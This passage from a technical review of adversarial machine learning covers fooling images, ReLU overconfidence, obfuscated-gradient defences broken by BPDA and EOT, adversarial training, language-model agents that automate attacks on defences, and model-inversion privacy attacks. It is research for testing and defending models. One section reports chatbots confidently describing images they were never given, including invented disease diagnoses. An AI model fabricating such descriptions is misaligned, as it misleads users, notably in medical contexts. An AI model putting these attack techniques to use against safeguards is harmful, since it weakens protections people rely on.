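Evolution did worst on dogs and cats, which have an unusually large number of ImageNet classes. Perhaps the network was harder to fool because it had been trained on so many of these animals. Or perhaps an image that scores highly as one small dog also scores highly as several others, so softmax divides the probability among them.

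Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiments on AlexNet and two later networks: ResNet-50, which is also convolutional, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They also added a much simpler attack, also called SPOOF, which starts with a black picture. At each step, it sets the red, green or blue value of a random pixel to a random level and keeps the change if the network's confidence in the target class rises. The table gives the median confidence for each attack, with the number of queries per class in brackets.

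| Network | Patterned (2,000) | Direct (8,000) | Direct (50,000) | SPOOF (50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.8% | 25.9% | 99.9% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.6% | 28.7% | 79.5% | 98.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.5% | 95.1% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

The first two AlexNet figures closely match the original results. The third shows that the low median for static in 2014 came mostly from stopping too early. SPOOF changed less than 4% of the pixels, so the pictures that ViT-B/16 labelled with near certainty were almost entirely black. The medians don't show that confidence stayed low for some classes, which brought SPOOF's mean on AlexNet down to 75.4%.

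Some fooling images evolved for one network also fool another, though less reliably than the first network's confidence might suggest. Nguyen and colleagues trained two ImageNet networks of the same design from different random starting weights. The networks agreed on the label for 64.4% of the images evolved for one of them, but both were at least 99% confident for only 6.1%. When the designs differed, AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet did so for 17.3% of those evolved for AlexNet. Random guessing among 1,000 labels would match the intended label about 0.1% of the time.

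Combining several networks did not stop the attack either. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images against the average confidence of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet. After 4,000 generations the median confidence was 65.2%, and 231 classes had an image at 90% or more. CaffeNet is a close variant of AlexNet, so this was not a very demanding test of whether combining networks helps.

### Giving the network a class for nonsense

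A network with only digit classes has no way to label an image "none of these". Nguyen and colleagues gave LeNet an eleventh class containing 6,000 patterned fooling images, retrained it, and evolved new images to fool the retrained network. They added 1,000 of the new images to the class and repeated the process until they had trained 15 networks. Median confidence on the new fooling images varied, with a low of 72.5% for the fourth network, but it was still 99.15% for the fifteenth. By then, about a quarter of the training set were fooling images.

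The same remedy worked much better on ImageNet. One round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images added as a 1,001st class cut the median confidence of newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. The extra class had to be about seven times as large as a normal class, because retraining with fewer examples did not prevent fooling.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on how easily a network can tell the patterns from the real data. CPPN pictures have smooth shading and strict symmetry, which photographs rarely have. Handwritten digits are simple strokes on a plain background, so they are harder to separate from CPPN pictures. In a further test that supports this explanation, the retrained ImageNet network put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder pictures into the fooling class, although none of them were in its training data. It had apparently learned to detect the style of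 CPPN pictures, whether or not they showed anything. This makes the drop to 11.7% less reassuring, since an attacker can switch to another style.

Gupta and colleagues tried the remedy on their three networks but retrained only the final layer, which takes less computation. AlexNet's median confidence on new patterned images was still 84.0%, far above the 11.7% that Nguyen and colleagues got by training the whole network. The earlier layers probably need to change for the network to learn the style. Retraining the final layer did work in one case, reducing ResNet-50's confidence in static from 79.5% to 2.6%. But SPOOF, with three times as many queries as before, raised the confidence of all three retrained networks back to at least 97%.

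Nguyen and colleagues trace the problem to the kind of model. A discriminative model learns *p(y|X)*, the probability of each label *y* given an image *X*. It only has to draw boundaries between the classes, and the territory on the "lion" side of every boundary can be vastly larger than the part that contains pictures of lions. An image deep inside that territory gets a high confidence even if it resembles no lion. A generative model learns the joint probability

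$$p(y,X)=p(y\mid X)\,p(X)$$

and so it also gives *p(X)*, which measures how likely such an image is to occur at all. A system could distrust any label for an image with a very low *p(X)*. In 2014 generative models could not handle pictures as large as ImageNet's, so Nguyen and colleagues left the idea untested. By late 2018 it looked weaker, because Nalisnick and colleagues had found that generative models can give a high probability to images quite unlike those they were trained on.

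### Why confidence grows with distance

For one large family of networks there is a proof that confidence rises towards 100% far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Such a network is linear within each of a finite number of regions, so every logit there is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant:

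$$z_k(x)=v_k\cdot x+a_k$$

Now multiply an input *x* by a growing number α, which moves it away from zero in a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves a region cannot return to it. As there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between two logits is

$$z_1(\alpha x)-z_2(\alpha x)=\alpha\,(v_1-v_2)\cdot x+(a_1-a_2)$$

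The first term grows in proportion to α and the second stays fixed. Unless two classes have exactly the same weights there, one class's lead over all the others grows with α for almost every direction, and softmax turns that lead into a confidence that approaches 1.

With two classes and a gap of *g*, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−*g*)), so a gap of 2 gives 88%. If the constants are zero, making the input five times as large raises the gap to 10 and the confidence to 99.995%, although the input contains no new evidence for either class. A common way to reduce overconfidence is to divide all the logits by a fixed number, called the temperature. Dividing by 5 brings the gap back to 2 and the confidence to 88%, but making the input another five times as large raises the confidence to 99.995% again.

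Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. In the three-pixel classifier from the first section, this limits the lead for "cat" to 1.4, reached at (1, 0, 1), and so limits confidence in "cat" to 80%. A real image has thousands of pixels, which leaves room for a much larger lead. Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and scaled each one up until an ordinarily trained network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they then clipped the pixel values to the legal range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on about 99% or more of the images.

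The theorem doesn't cover ViT-B/16, the easiest network to fool in the experiments of Gupta and colleagues. This network isn't piecewise linear, because transformers contain smooth functions and a step that rescales their internal values. Its weakness must have another cause, or at least needs another proof.

By contrast, Hein and colleagues prove that the probabilities a radial basis function network assigns to the classes approach an even split as an input moves away from all the points stored in the network's units. They tried to train ReLU networks to behave similarly by filling half of each training batch with noise images and penalising any confidence in them. In a stronger version, called ACET, they used PGD to find the most confidently classified image near each noise image and penalised confidence in that image instead. The table shows the average confidence of three CIFAR-10 networks.

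| Input | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered by PGD to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100's classes | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Training on plain noise barely helped against a deliberate search for nearby inputs that produced high confidence. ACET held up well against that search, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures, but it made no difference for photographs of unfamiliar things, which are much closer to the training data than noise is. The theorem still applied to the ACET network, which reached 99.9% confidence when noise was scaled by a median factor of 45.3 instead of 8.1.

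Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change of architecture could remove the problem. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes such a change, adding an extra class to the output, and proves that for ReLU networks this class comes to dominate the original ones as an input moves far from the training data. This deals with the distant inputs covered by the theorem, but guarantees nothing about static within the valid range of brightness.

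### Can people guess the label?

Nguyen and colleagues noticed that many of their patterned images make sense once you know the label. The image labelled "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the one labelled "baseball" has red stitching on white. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 48 of the patterned images to about 200 people. Each image came with two labels, AlexNet's and one taken at random from another image, and people were asked which one the machine had chosen. They picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

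In a harder version, people saw all 48 labels at once, and 88% of them chose the machine's label more often than chance. When a new group saw the same labels but was asked only "What is this?", 90% did so. Another test used eight images of static, and 81% of people matched the machine more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a better guide to the machine's mistakes than researchers had assumed.

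Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that these are percentages of people, not of correct answers. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone who guesses will match the machine once on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with at least two matches as agreeing with it, along with half of those with exactly one. By this measure, people guessing at random would show 45% agreement. The average person in the 48-label experiment matched the machine on 10.1% of the images, compared with 2.1% for guessing, and none of the 335 people in the two versions of the experiment matched it on half of the images.

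Most of the agreement came from a minority of the images, such as the "chain-link fence", which does look like a chain-link fence. On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was no better than chance. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using colour and rough shape to rule out unlikely labels, so they ran the test again with labels that shared those features. For example, AlexNet labels an image containing a glowing orange curve as a volcano, and people had to choose among volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp. Across ten such images, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. The lower figure is barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

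The researchers picked those alternatives by eye to be confusing, which partly explains the low score. Still, AlexNet had chosen "volcano" with over 99% confidence from 1,000 labels, including the other three. In a further experiment that did not depend on confusing labels, Dujmović and colleagues used gradients to make new static images that fooled AlexNet or ResNet-18, and asked people which of three images matched a given class. People did no better than chance overall, and they did not do significantly better than chance on any single image.

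I think the reply is right about the amount of agreement, which is modest and varies greatly from image to image.

But it doesn't refute the distinction Zhou and Firestone (2018) draw, in the preprint of their study, between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A classifier's scores can't capture this difference, because softmax only compares the classes with one another. An image that is slightly like a bagel and nothing like any other class can therefore get the same 99% as a photograph of a bagel.

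### Questions reduced to one word

Text models have a similar weakness. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) started with sensible inputs and deleted words until little was left. Their method, input reduction, uses the gradient to estimate how much each word contributes to the model's confidence in its answer, then removes the least important word. It repeats this until any further removal would change the answer. To find the shortest versions, the researchers also tried several alternative deletions at each step.

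One model answers questions about a paragraph of text. Given a passage about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", it correctly picked out "Colorado Springs experiments" with 78% confidence. After input reduction cut the question down to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with 91% confidence.

Reductions this large were typical. Shortened questions about paragraphs and about photographs both averaged 2.3 words. In a third task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the second sentence shrank to an average of 1.5 words. The models' confidence fell slightly on the two text tasks and rose on the photographs. People did much worse than the models with the shortened inputs, and their score on the paragraph questions dropped from 80.6 to 31.7 out of 100, while their accuracy on the photograph questions dropped from 76.1% to 40.6%.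 When Feng and colleagues showed people a reduced input beside one with words deleted at random, people preferred each about equally often.

The paragraph and the photograph stayed intact, so a model could still make a decent guess at what someone would ask about them, but its confidence did not reflect the loss of the question. Feng and colleagues retrained the models to spread their probability evenly over the possible answers when given a reduced input. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed, and the shortest questions about paragraphs grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. The increase was less than one word for the other two tasks.

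### Noise and missing images in newer models

Many newer systems match pictures with free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. CLIP, a widely used example, turns an image and a caption into two lists of numbers and scores how closely they point in the same direction, where 1 is a perfect match. Real pairs score only about 0.3, which leaves room for a fooling image to score much higher. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, used gradients to build one image to match the titles of ten famous paintings at once, by repeatedly raising whichever of the ten scores was lowest. The paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles. The unrecognisable image scored at least 0.54 with every title, so a CLIP-based image search for "Mona Lisa" would rank it above the painting itself.

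Noise can also expose faults that matter for ordinary photographs. In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) fed white noise to DINOv2 and DINOv3, two families of networks that learn from images without labels. These networks cut an image into small squares and compute a list of features for each. Neighbouring squares of white noise are unrelated, so their features should not form a pattern, but in DINOv3 they formed smooth waves across the whole image.

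The same few directions in the features also dominated on real photographs. In the medium-sized DINOv3, they made up 2% of all directions but accounted for 65% of the variation, obscuring differences between objects and their backgrounds. Lin and colleagues scaled these directions down, using measurements from noise alone. On one collection of photographs, the share in which a standard method correctly located an object rose from 27.0% to 58.7%. They trace the pattern to a training task in which the network predicts the features of hidden squares, which apparently leads it to fill in content even when there is none.

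Chatbots that accept images can describe images they were never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models described visual details over 60% of the time, with no sign of doubt. When the questions included extra instructions that testers commonly add, most models did so 90 to 100% of the time. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from several kinds of missing medical image, 200 times for each kind. Its answers leaned heavily towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma.

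Models can still score well on tests when they invent the images. Across six benchmarks of visual understanding, four leading models kept on average 70 to 80% of their accuracy when Asadi and colleagues withheld the images. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. Without seeing any X-rays, it beat all the leading models on new questions and outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average.

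*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) attributes the behaviour to training data that never contain a question whose image is missing. Like the classifier with no class for nonsense, the model is never taught what to do in that case. When a question's wording gives away much of the answer, a model that ignores the image also does almost as well in training as one that uses it. For 46.1% of questions from ten subject areas, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image. Providing the image raised accuracy by 77.3 percentage points in one area and by only 1.2 in another. More training data of the same kind would not distinguish a model that uses the image from one that guesses from the wording.

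## Defences that failed when attacks were fitted to them

Retraining a network on fooling images worked against the attack that had produced them, but a different attack still fooled the network. Most defences against adversarial examples have failed in a similar way. Their designers tested them with attacks written for undefended networks, and the defences failed when other researchers later tried adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

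Detectors, which reject images that seem altered, were among the early defences to fail. An attacker has to fool both the detector and the classifier, and can do so by combining the two aims in one loss and following its gradient. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got adversarial examples past ten published detectors. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that the share of defences whose designers had tried an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, yet the defences kept failing.

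### Gradients that lead nowhere

By early 2018, most designers tested their defences with PGD or a similar attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that many new defences withstood these attacks only because they spoiled the gradient. An attack that follows the gradient works only if the gradient points towards a higher loss. When it doesn't, the attack fails and the evaluator records the network as robust, although changes to the input that fool it still exist.

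The general name for this is gradient masking. A network can learn to mask its gradients during training. Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" for masking that the defence's design makes unavoidable, and they describe three forms: shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step that has no usable slope. Suppose the three-pixel classifier from the first section rounds every pixel to two decimal places before it computes its score. A very slight change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never moves. The image (0.5, 0.2, 0.8) then looks safe, even though (0.47, 0.23, 0.77) is within the budget of 0.03 and still gives *m* = −0.05 and the answer "dog".

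The way round this is to run the defence unchanged when computing the output, and to swap the troublesome step for a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call the method backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Many defences apply a clean-up step *g* that hardly changes an ordinary image, so the simplest approximation treats *g* as if it did nothing:

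$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

In the rounding example this gives (1, −2, 2), the gradient of the undefended classifier, and one step of the attack finds the harmful change. On a real network the approximation is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack needs more steps. The attack must still use the real clean-up step when it computes the output. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation for the output as well, the attack became useless against one defence and many times weaker against another.

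Stochastic gradients come from defences that use randomness, for example by resizing each image by a random amount. A gradient computed for one random size may be no help at the next. The remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over many random draws *t* of the transformation:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

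Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence feeds its own output back in many times, which makes it behave like an extremely deep network. Over 50 rounds, a gradient that shrinks to 0.8 of its size each round ends at about 0.00001 of its original size, and one that grows by a factor of 1.2 each round ends about 9,000 times larger. An attacker can avoid the loop, *g*, by searching only among images that it leaves unchanged. To do this, the attacker writes the image as *x* = *h*(*z*), where *h* is a smooth function with *g*(*h*(*z*)) = *h*(*z*), and searches over *z*.

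### Nine defences from one conference

For a test of how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues took the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. In a talk about the work, Athalye and colleagues count 13 defence papers there, nine of which argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, always under the threat model that the designers had chosen. (Later accounts often round this to seven broken defences.)

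The table shows four of the seven, with the accuracy under the strongest attack that the designers had tried and under the new one.

| Defence | Obstacle to the attack | Designers' test | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding: turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations: for example, rebuilding an image from patches of clean ones | Shattered and stochastic | over 60% | 0% |
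| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend: moves an image towards likelier ones with a generative model | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

The designers of random resizing had dismissed an attack over many more random choices as "computationally impossible", but EOT was such an attack. It made the network give the attacker's chosen wrong label for every image, even when Athalye and colleagues counted the attack on an image as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

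The designers of stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off units inside the network, had tested it only against an attack that takes a single gradient step. An attack that averaged gradients over ten random draws at each step reduced its accuracy to 0%. Another of the seven measures how far an input lies from its neighbours. Its designers told Athalye and colleagues that they hadn't meant it as a defence, though they had argued that it was hard to evade. An attacker who ignored it could still make high-confidence adversarial examples that it failed to detect, which reduced accuracy to 5%.

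Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with the nearest one that an image generator can produce. They found adversarial digits that the generator could produce, so a perfect version of the defence would have left them unchanged and scored 0%. The real version searches for the nearest digit imperfectly, and this damaged the adversarial ones. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time. The remaining protection came from the imperfect search rather than from the idea behind the defence.

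### Checking whether the attack works

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the 2019 guide by Carlini, Athalye and others, turns this experience into a checklist. The first items are a precise threat model, an adaptive attack, and public code and weights so that others can repeat the test. Much of the rest of the checklist is for checking the attack itself. The table lists the main checks and, for each, the result that should worry an evaluator. Athalye and colleagues had listed the first five of these warning signs in 2018.

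| Check | Warning sign | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Compare an iterative attack with a single step | The single step does better | The iterative search is stuck |
| Run a black-box attack | It does better than the white-box attack | The gradients are misleading |
| Remove the limit on the change | Some accuracy remains | The attack is failing, since it could now replace the whole picture |
| Raise the budget in stages | Accuracy stops falling | The attack isn't using the extra room |
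| Try 100,000 or more random changes | They succeed where the gradient attack fails | The gradient points the wrong way |
| Add more steps and more random starts | Accuracy keeps falling | The attack stopped too early |
| Compare the adaptive attack with standard ones | A standard attack does better | The adaptive attack is badly built |

Randomised defences need averaging on top of this, and defences with non-differentiable steps need something like BPDA.

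Thermometer encoding had shown one of these signs in its designers' own results. Combined with adversarial training, it had 80% accuracy under their white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another network. An attacker who can see the weights should never do worse than one who can't, so the 80% figure had to be too high.

Scoring can also hide a weakness. Suppose one attack fools the first 50 of 100 images and another fools the last 50. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, so reporting the lower of the two gives 50%. But an attacker could use whichever attack works on each image, so the true accuracy is 0%. Evaluators should take the worst result for each image, then average.

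The absence of the five signs of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues listed in 2018 is weak evidence that a defence is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test. Defences that inject random noise can show none of the signs and still owe most of their apparent robustness to obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might not cover every case.

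### Thirteen more defences

Tramèr and colleagues returned to the question in 2020, when nearly every designer was running an adaptive attack of some kind. They took thirteen defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, choosing them for the variety of their ideas. They circumvented all thirteen using only well-known techniques. The designers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own.

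Their re-test of *k*-winners-take-all shows how such an investigation goes. In this defence, each layer keeps only its largest values, the top tenth in the version tested, and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly. The designers intended these jumps to deprive attackers of a useful gradient. On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the designers reported 13.1% accuracy for the defence alone and 50.0% when combined with adversarial training.

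Tramèr and colleagues first noticed that the original tests had run gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts, and that the only black-box attack was a transfer attack. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. When they then ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss swung up and down without rising reliably, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck.

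A plot of the network's scores close to an image showed why. The scores formed small plateaus with sudden drops and rises between them, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. The gradient describes only the plateau around the image, not the scores beyond its edge. So Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at each step. After 100 steps, or about two million altered copies per image, accuracy was 0% for the defence alone and 0.16% with adversarial training.

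With adversarial training alone, the network keeps close to half of its accuracy at this budget. Adding *k*-winners-take-all removed nearly all of that protection, presumably because the attack used in training could not find adversarial examples for the network to learn from.

Another of the thirteen was a detector that adds noise to an image and checks whether the logits shift suspiciously. Its designers had reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples. Standard attacks tend to produce images that are either barely misclassified, so noise reverses the error, or misclassified with abnormal confidence, and the detector could spot both. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered an image until its logits matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class. Detection fell to 17%, or 10% for a more elaborate version with ten sources of noise. Once they also averaged over the noise,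 the detector caught none and flagged unaltered photographs more often than adversarial ones.

Another defence appeared strong because of a step equivalent to log(exp(*y*)), which in exact arithmetic returns *y*. On a computer, this step produced unstable gradients that stopped the standard attacks, and removing it broke the defence.

Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the designers of all thirteen defences, and all but one group, which didn't reply, accepted that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues claim only that nobody had yet tested the ideas behind the defences hard enough to show that they help, not that the ideas are worthless. I don't think any of the original figures are credible after this, though weaker versions of a few of the claims may be true.

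The same failures still occur. Diffusion purification, a popular newer defence, adds noise to an image and has an image generator clean it up before classification. According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey of robustness testing, Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that the defence's robustness collapses once the attacker computes the gradients correctly and samples the randomness properly. Running the purification several times and taking a majority vote did not prevent this.

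### Training on the worst case

Two of the nine defences from 2018 did not obfuscate their gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce what their designers had claimed. Both were forms of adversarial training, that is, training on adversarial examples. In the version of Mądry and colleagues, training looks for the weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

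The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed change δ that raises the loss ℓ the most, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep this worst loss low on average. Mądry and colleagues approximate the inner maximum with PGD. They attack each batch of images against the current weights, then update the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

The toy classifier's cat image has *m* = 0.1, which gives a loss of 0.644. The worst change of at most 0.03 per pixel lowers *m* to −0.05 and raises the loss to 0.718. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the 0.644, while adversarial training adjusts them to lower the 0.718. For a linear score, the worst change always lowers *m* by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, which here is 0.03 × 5 = 0.15. Adversarial training therefore discourages large weights on pixels that help only slightly.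 In an image with thousands of pixels, an attacker combines the small effects of many such weights.

The defence of Mądry and colleagues survived because they added no component that blocks the gradient, and they trained against much the same search that a later evaluator would run. Their own tests also covered all five warning signs. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), the network kept only 47% accuracy. The other survivor, cascade adversarial training, saved time by preparing strong adversarial examples on one network and using single-step attacks to train the next. It kept about 15% accuracy at half that budget, where the method of Mądry and colleagues kept over 70%. It counts as a survivor because its designers had attacked it properly and reported the poor score.

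The protection from adversarial training is only as good as the attack used in it. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training scored 80% against its designers' attack, which they had also used in training, but 30% against BPDA, well below adversarial training alone. Talluri also reports a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training that balances ordinary accuracy against robustness, masks gradients at some settings of batch size, learning rate and the weight given to each aim.

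Adversarial training also takes much more computation than ordinary training. Each PGD step needs a gradient calculation, so training with seven steps takes about eight calculations for each one in ordinary training. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, adds that the network may need to be much larger, which increases the difference further. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues noted that the method was hard to apply at the scale of ImageNet, and that training on L-infinity changes gave only limited protection under other norms.

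Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images too. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) trained networks to recognise the people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. An ordinary network got 84.5% of new photographs right. Adversarial training against small changes to the images reduced this to 81.8%, and training against larger changes reduced it to 74.8%.

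### Handing the attack to a language model

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own attack. Five years later, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, measured how well language-model agents could automate them. These agents can read files, write and run code, and decide what to do next. Each agent receives a defence's code, a working version of the defended classifier, a budget and 1,000 images, and must return an altered version of each image. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

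The benchmark has 75 defences in two groups. Twenty-four come from a self-study course, where the teachers had rewritten published defences to be short and easy to analyse. The other 51 are research code as people had released it. To find them, Carlini and colleagues filtered more than 600,000 preprints down to 211 varied defences with public code, then tried to run each one. Most still did not work after a few hours, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions, and 46 papers were left. (Some papers yielded more than one implementation.)

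General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues built an agent that works in four stages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it ran the classifier for 31 of the 51 real defences, got a usable gradient for 22, completed a single-step attack for 13 and extended it to an iterative attack for 11. Most failures came in the first two stages, before any attack began. When the agent got stuck on the gradient, the cause was nearly always a non-differentiable step, the problem that BPDA addresses. In one case it invented a gradient that just returned the sum of the pixels, which is nonzero but useless.

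The version published in July 2025, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, includes stronger models.

| Attacker | Exercise-style code | Real code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 perform almost equally on the exercises, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many defences on real code. A test made only of tidy exercises would have missed most of this difference and badly overstated what both models could do in practice.

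Some of the difficulty had little to do with security. None of the models in the March 2025 tests broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, an old software library, because they kept calling functions that it doesn't have. Several of the defences already had published attacks, which may have made some successes easier, but probably not by much, because giving a model the attack paper hardly improved its score. These are the newest scores published for the benchmark, and coding agents have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so current ones would probably score well above 37%. Even 37% is some evidence against the view that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

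### The same mistake in privacy research

In their October 2026 study, Smith and colleagues found that researchers testing privacy defences had been using fixed attacks in much the same way. These defences are meant to stop attackers from reconstructing the faces in a network's training data. The attacker starts with an image generator that turns a list of numbers into a face, then follows the network's gradients to adjust the numbers until the network classifies the face as a particular person from its training data. A separate classifier is then used to check whether the face shows that person.

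Researchers usually ran this attack with the same loss and learning rate (the size of its steps) whatever the defence, even when the defence worked by changing the gradients. Smith and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by ten and replaced the loss with either ordinary cross-entropy or a variant borrowed from one of the defences, NegLS. This variant keeps a useful gradient when the network is already confident. The table shows how often the judge recognised the right person in reconstructions from FaceScrub, another collection of celebrity photographs.

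| Network | Standard attack | Strongest of the three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |

NegLS seemed to cut leakage to about an eighth of the undefended level under the standard attack, but under the adapted attacks leakage was more than two thirds of that level. NegLS therefore still gave some protection. The increase varied with the dataset, and on CelebA measured leakage with NegLS rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%. But measured leakage rose in 25 of 26 combinations of network and dataset. The changes to the attacks were fairly simple, so a more determined attacker might recover more.

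The success rate also depended on the judge. Smith and colleagues had a second judge, made robust by adversarial training, score the same faces from the standard attack. The success rate rose from 43.0% to 90.1% for a network adversarially trained with the larger budget, and fell from 82.3% to 46.3% for the undefended network. They treat neither judge's scores as ground truth, and the disagreement is large enough that ranking defences by either one alone looks unreliable.

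The adapted attacks left only one combination unchanged, the FaceScrub network that Torp and colleagues had deliberately pushed towards brittle features. Its leakage stayed at 5.8%. Smith and colleagues leave open whether any practical defence can protect privacy without making a network easier to fool with adversarial examples.

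## AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

An adaptive attack takes a lot of expert work and tests a single defence. It is hard to rank a hundred defences this way, because a defence tested with a weak attack may score higher than one tested with a strong attack. A ranking needs the same test for every defence.

Libraries of ready-made attacks do not guarantee comparable scores. CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox all contain code for PGD and many other attacks, but each tester still chooses the attack, the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts. Two people can therefore use the same library on the same network and get different scores. Croce and colleagues give an example in the instructions for their RobustBench software. Foolbox's PGD, with its default settings, left an adversarially trained network with 58% accuracy on 50 CIFAR-10 images,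 while two stronger attacks left it with 52% on the same images. The difference is only three images, but six percentage points is more than the gap between first and eighth place on the leaderboard they later built.

Earlier attempts to rank defences had other problems. Competitions in 2017 and 2018 had deadlines, so they covered only the defences that existed at the time. The DEEPSEC benchmark averaged its results over several attacks, although a real attacker would use whichever one worked.

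### Four attacks with nothing to tune

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a test that requires no choices from the tester. They traced many weak evaluations to PGD's fixed step size and cross-entropy loss, and replaced both.

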